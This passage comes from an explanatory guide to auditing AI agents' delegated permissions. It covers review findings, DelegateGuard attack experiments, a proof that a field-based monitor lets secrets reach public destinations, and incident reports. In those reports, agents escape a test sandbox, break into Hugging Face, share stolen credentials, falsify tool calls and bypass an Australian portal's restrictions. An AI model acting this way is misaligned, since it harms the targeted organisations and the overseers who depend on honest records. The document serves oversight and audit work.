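6. Look for gaps, such as missing record numbers, late entries, or calls that the gateway never logged.
7. Assign a finding, and note the cause separately.

Step 3 uses the time of acceptance because that was the last moment the payment system could have refused. The reviewer should also compare the action with the instructions in B's prompt and the stated purpose, but keep the result separate from step 4, since neither the instructions nor the purpose limited what B could do.

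It is best to read the agent's own explanation after comparing its actions with the record, because a reviewer who reads it first may look only for entries that fit the explanation.

### Five possible findings

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside scope | The authority in force covered the action | B pays supplier 88 300 euros at 10:05 |
| Outside scope and refused | The authority did not cover the action, and an enforcement point stopped it | B tries to pay 700 euros at 10:05 |
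| Outside scope and carried out | The authority did not cover the action, but it happened anyway | B pays 600 euros at 10:05 because of a fault in the payment system |
| Inside a scope that was too wide | The authority covered the action, but should not have | B pays supplier 91 at 10:05, although its task concerned only supplier 88 |
| Undeterminable | The surviving records fit more than one answer | Someone pays 80 euros at 10:25 and the log has no token identifier |

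A refusal still deserves attention because it may be the only sign that an agent was hijacked. If the reviewer can't determine whether an action was permitted, they should name the missing record so that somebody can fix the logging.

A reviewer who calls a scope too wide needs a standard outside the grant, such as the company's policy at the time, the task Dana set, or an instruction that nobody enforced. Otherwise the judgement is only hindsight, since almost any scope looks too wide after something has gone wrong.

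In the earlier example, the token service mistakenly grants B 5,000 euros. If B then pays 3,000 euros, the payment is inside a scope that was too wide, because A's grant also permitted it. If the service had granted B 6,000 euros and B had paid 5,500, the payment would be outside scope, because A could pay only 5,000.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how much damage an overly broad grant can do. They ran 45 attacks against *DelegateGuard*, which blocked all of them when the user's original grant was as narrow as the task required. They then added one outside address to the grant, as an administrator might for convenience, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The same enforcement code now stopped only the 15 attacks in which an agent tried to act after permission was withdrawn. A reviewer who compared the other 30 with the grant alone would have judged them all inside scope.

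Overly wide scopes may be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, which all controlled which tools an agent could see but did not check the arguments of each call by default. An agent with a payment tool could therefore use it for any amount unless the payment system set a limit.

### The verdict on B's payment

The finding on the 300 euros depends on whether Dana's withdrawal also covered the grants below A's, and on when the payment system accepted B's request. N-59, the record of the withdrawal, must include its scope, and the payment system's log must include the time of acceptance.

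Suppose the withdrawal covered B's grant and the payment system accepted the request at 10:12. B could then still read supplier 88's invoices but no longer had the right to pay, so the finding is "outside scope and carried out". If the payment system had accepted the request at 10:09 and moved the money at 10:12, the payment would be inside scope. It would also be inside scope if Dana had withdrawn only A's right to pay and left B's grant in place.

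The finding does not establish that B did anything wrong. The cause depends on other entries:

| What the logs contain | Cause | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system applied the withdrawal at 10:14, and the company tolerates a delay of five minutes | Expected delay | Whoever chose five minutes |
| The payment system applied it at 10:14, and the company tolerates one minute | The withdrawal arrived late | The team that distributes withdrawals |
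| The payment system applied it at 10:11 | The payment system failed to enforce it | The payment team |
| Nothing about when the payment system applied it | Unknown | Whoever maintains the payment log |

In the first two cases, B used a token that the payment system still accepted, and B may have had no way of knowing about the withdrawal. These cases show a delay in withdrawal, not a fault of the agent. If the harness log showed that B had received a notice at 10:11 that Dana had ended all payments, B's attempt would be a fault in its behaviour, even if the payment system had refused it. A delay and an agent fault can also occur together, and the reviewer should then record both.

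It is better to record payments made during a tolerated delay as outside scope and give the delay as the cause. A company that counted them as inside scope would have an incentive to tolerate longer delays, because that would reduce the number of payments outside scope.

An enforcement point can prevent this kind of payment by checking the whole chain each time. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which a worker tried to finish its part after someone cancelled the orchestrator's task. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five attempts because the destinations were still on the list. *DelegateGuard* refused all five because the grant above the worker's had ended.

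Even a complete review establishes only the technical cause. Shah and Kathrotia point out that deciding who is responsible, legally or within the organisation, is a separate question.

### What "inside scope" cannot show

If B pays 300 euros at 10:05 on a forged invoice, the payment is inside scope. That finding means only that B was allowed to make that kind of payment.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a more general limit. They consider any monitor that decides by the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but does not examine the content or the volume of what the agent sends. Suppose a valid grant permits a destination that outsiders can read, such as a public comment page. The agent can then send any secret there and the monitor will allow it. The proof takes four steps:

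1. Choose a chain of grants that lets holder h, for purpose p, perform operation o on data with labels L and send the result to destination s, which outsiders can read.
2. The monitor permits a harmless message with these properties.
3. Replace the harmless text with a secret and leave h, p, o, L and s as they were. The monitor receives the same values as before, so it makes the same decision.
4. An outsider reads the secret at s.

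The argument also applies to a reviewer whose log contains only those fields. The harmless message and the secret would produce identical entries, and the reviewer would find both "inside scope". The reviewer can tell them apart only if the log includes the content, or at least a fingerprint of it. This is a good reason to log the full content of messages sent to outsiders, as in the high tier described earlier.

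The data label may not help either, because in the tests the worker declared the labels itself and could send an embargoed report without one. A log should therefore show whether a label came from the agent or from the system that supplied the data.

The experiments match the proof. The team ran five office workflows with a live model, Qwen2.5-7B, and attacked each in nine ways. Without protection, 38 of the 45 attacks leaked data. With *DelegateGuard*, nine did, and the system still completed all 45 harmless runs. All nine attacks that leaked data were on the code review workflow, where every attack succeeded and the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. The overall leak rate of 20 per cent therefore depends on one of the five workflows having a public destination, and is not a sound estimate for other systems.

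A content filter has the opposite weakness. In a separate test with 26 attacks, a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret leaked nothing, but it blocked four of five legitimate messages. *DelegateGuard* leaked three times and blocked no legitimate messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that a system needs both kinds of check, plus explicit rules for when an agent may disclose protected data. They have not yet built or tested that combination.

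### Routine reviews

Software can check every action against the permissions the agent had at the time, so reviewers don't have to wait for a complaint to find a violation. They can also use a few simple measures to tell whether a company's grants are getting broader or its log is getting worse. The figures below are for an invented week at Dana's company.

| Measure | Result | What it could mean |
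|---|---|---|
| Delegations with unchanged scope | 120 of 400 (30%) | Agents pass on everything by default |
| Permissions that nobody used before the grant ended | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | Grants are wider than the tasks need |
| Actions without a valid delegation identifier | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | Logging fails, or agents have a route around the gateway |
| Longest delay before a service applied a withdrawal | 4 minutes, with 3 payments accepted meanwhile | Services check for withdrawals too seldom |
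| Refused requests from one agent | 12 of 18 | Someone has hijacked the agent, or its task needs more authority |
| Undeterminable findings | 5 of 60 reviews (8%) | The log lacks necessary fields |

The share of unchanged scopes and the share of unused permissions can each mislead if read alone. Removing one pointless permission from every grant would bring the share of unchanged scopes to zero but barely change the share of unused permissions. Some unused permissions are also necessary, such as the right to cancel a faulty payment run, which an agent may need only once a year.

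Reviewers need to compare the amounts paid with the ceiling, as well as checking which permissions were used. B used its right to pay, so that permission does not count as unused, but if no sub-agent with B's task ever pays more than 300 euros, the company could lower the ceiling from 500.

People should also check a random sample of the software's findings. If the software is wrong about a share p of actions, the chance of finding no error among n sampled actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. After 100 checks without an error, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after 300 checks about 1 per cent. At 2,000 payments a week, an error rate of 1 per cent means the software is wrong about 20 payments a week.

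A company that has never done such a review can start with an exercise from an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. The company picks one agent in daily use and one important action it took in the past week. Using only existing records, the company then tries to establish the agent's identity, what it could do, why the system allowed the action and what influenced it. The exercise takes an afternoon and will probably uncover missing fields faster than a written logging policy would.

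Survey data suggest that many companies would struggle to review an agent's actions against the record. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity security software. In the survey, 99.7 per cent of IT and security leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on the data AI tools could access. When an agent last went beyond its intended access, fewer than one in five organisations detected it as it happened, and respondents often said detection took a day or longer. Only 36 per cent of IT respondents could always trace an agent's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it, and 42 per cent of leaders had no automatic way to remove access when a session ended.

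The figures come from a vendor whose products address this problem, and the article gives no sample size. They are also the respondents' own estimates. An organisation with poor logs may not know about its latest breach of scope, so the true detection rate could be even lower.

### How much better records help in a controlled test

Shah and Kathrotia measured whether fuller records help a reviewer to find faults. They built a harness that writes their proposed records and ran it 240 times. Half of the runs were harmless. The other half contained deliberate faults, 20 from each of six families:

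- planted instructions with a forged label of origin
- summaries of the agent's history that dropped a restriction set by the user
- stored memories that lost the limits attached to their source
- an approval used again after the system had returned to an earlier state
- a return to an earlier state that left old data on the model's server
- sub-agents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled labelled data

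They compared their records with two ordinary logs, one with standard OpenTelemetry spans and one with only tool calls. They reported the percentages below, and the counts are calculated from those percentages.

| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spans | 28 of 120 (23.3%) | 42 of 120 (35.0%) | 13 of 120 (10.8%) |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 (16.7%) | 0 | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
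| New records, with fixed checks only | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 0 | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| New records, with a model's checks added | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | 0 | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |

The check on the standard spans missed faults and raised false alarms. The spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so the check flagged many privileged actions that a user had approved, and only 28 of its 70 alarms were real faults. The fixed checks on the new records needed no model and missed only ten summaries, which had dropped a restriction by rewording it. A model caught eight of them.

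Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields and tried again to identify the faulty step. The share of correct answers fell from 98.3 per cent to 65.0 per cent without the fields for authorisation and the server's cache, to 48.3 per cent without the links between pieces of information, and to 83.3 per cent without the before-and-after record of rewritten text.

The fall to 65.0 per cent is the most relevant result for permission narrowing, but it is hard to interpret. The test removed the authorisation and cache fields together, so their effects cannot be separated. The loss was 40 runs, exactly the size of two families. The reused approvals and the old server data are the obvious candidates, although the paper does not give results by family. If those two families account for the loss, the figure may not reflect sub-agents' permissions at all. Only one family concerned those permissions,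 and it mixed them with data labels.

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, which affects the results. Each family of faults breaks something that one of the proposed fields describes, so the checks will detect the fault in a log that has that field and miss it in a log that doesn't. The test confirms that the checks work when the right fields are present, but it cannot predict detection rates for faults that nobody planned. They call for trials with live models in production. They also cite a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early methods found the responsible step in only 14.2 per cent of cases.

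The Agent Flight Recorder's searches for delegations had a similar weakness, since they relied on an incident that the designers had planted. The best-documented evidence of failures that nobody planted comes from the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that the company OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lists the signs that its staff had seen:

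| Date | What staff saw | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages through an internal software server, and internet access that the rules did not allow | Leaders of incident response still did not know what the messages meant in early July |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity | They traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided that the test could continue |
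| 5 July | An outage, then an unauthorised user account on the server | They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | They investigated, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company | They contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |

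Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The link was identified four days later, a week after the attack ended and 55 days after the sign in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

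The two companies made the connection by comparing their records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. This comparison was step 5 of the review procedure on a large scale, and neither company could have done it alone. Hugging Face also reconstructed its side in a technical postmortem. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

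OpenAI's account of how it made the link does not mention records of delegated permissions. Such records were not needed to judge the attack itself, because nobody had authorised the agents to enter Hugging Face. But earlier, in May, a record of each workload's scope would have made it easier to recognise forbidden access, because some research workloads were allowed limited internet access and others none. Many workloads also shared one credential for the software server, so, as with any shared account, the credential did not identify which workload was using it.

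A log of official delegations would not have shown how the agents organised themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had received work from it, directly or through others. Although the assignments resembled delegation, the coordinator had no authority to pass on, and no token service was involved. The agents also shared stolen credentials on the board. A narrowing log would show all of this only as actions without a valid grant.

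METR's investigators worked mainly from two sources, neither of them a permission record. They had 1.2 million entries from the board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned. Their questions concerned behaviour and collaboration, and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit, so they had less need of permission records than an auditor would. Their difficulties were still much the same as those in Dana's case:

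- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The team estimated those times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- **Missing entries.** To measure the gaps, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.
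- **False entries.** In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the transcript showed something other than what really happened. The cases that the team found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.
- **Volume.** Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, used about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing credits, and caught the agents in several errors.

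One of those reading agents made a mistake that a record of grants could have corrected. An agent in the incident had proposed a malicious change to private Hugging Face code with a harmless description. The reading agent suggested that the change might be less worrying than it looked, because other agents on the message board had approved it and the code's owner might have approved it too. But the board had no authority to approve anything, and the owner had not issued a grant. A human or AI reviewer who has to start from the chain of grants is less likely to accept approval from an agent's peers as permission.

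The investigators began at OpenAI on 29 July with about 285 transcripts and did not receive the much larger set until their third visit in mid-August, after which they substantially revised their report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. A list of each agent's permissions would be a small addition to that material.

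OpenAI's main remedy for late detection is software that monitors the models' reasoning and actions. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also plans to extend the monitoring of identity and access systems, but does not mention a log of delegated scopes.

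### The Australian portal

Another OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines when it met access restrictions on an Australian government portal. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it got around them and opened non-public files. This happened on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme, did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. The article does not identify which records revealed the access or whether they included a record of the agent's permissions.

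Two organisations set limits on the agent in this case, so the comparison should include the portal's restrictions as well as the agent's grant. A user cannot give an agent the right to open files that the user may not open. Even if the grant read "may research on the internet", the correct finding would therefore be "outside scope and carried out". A reviewer with only the grant might call the access inside scope. The agent's operator could reach the correct finding only by logging the portal's refusal and treating later attempts to open the same files as suspect.

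The same article contrasts the 84 days with an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent under evaluation tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Staff noticed because their monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the test system, and they contained the incident within an hour.
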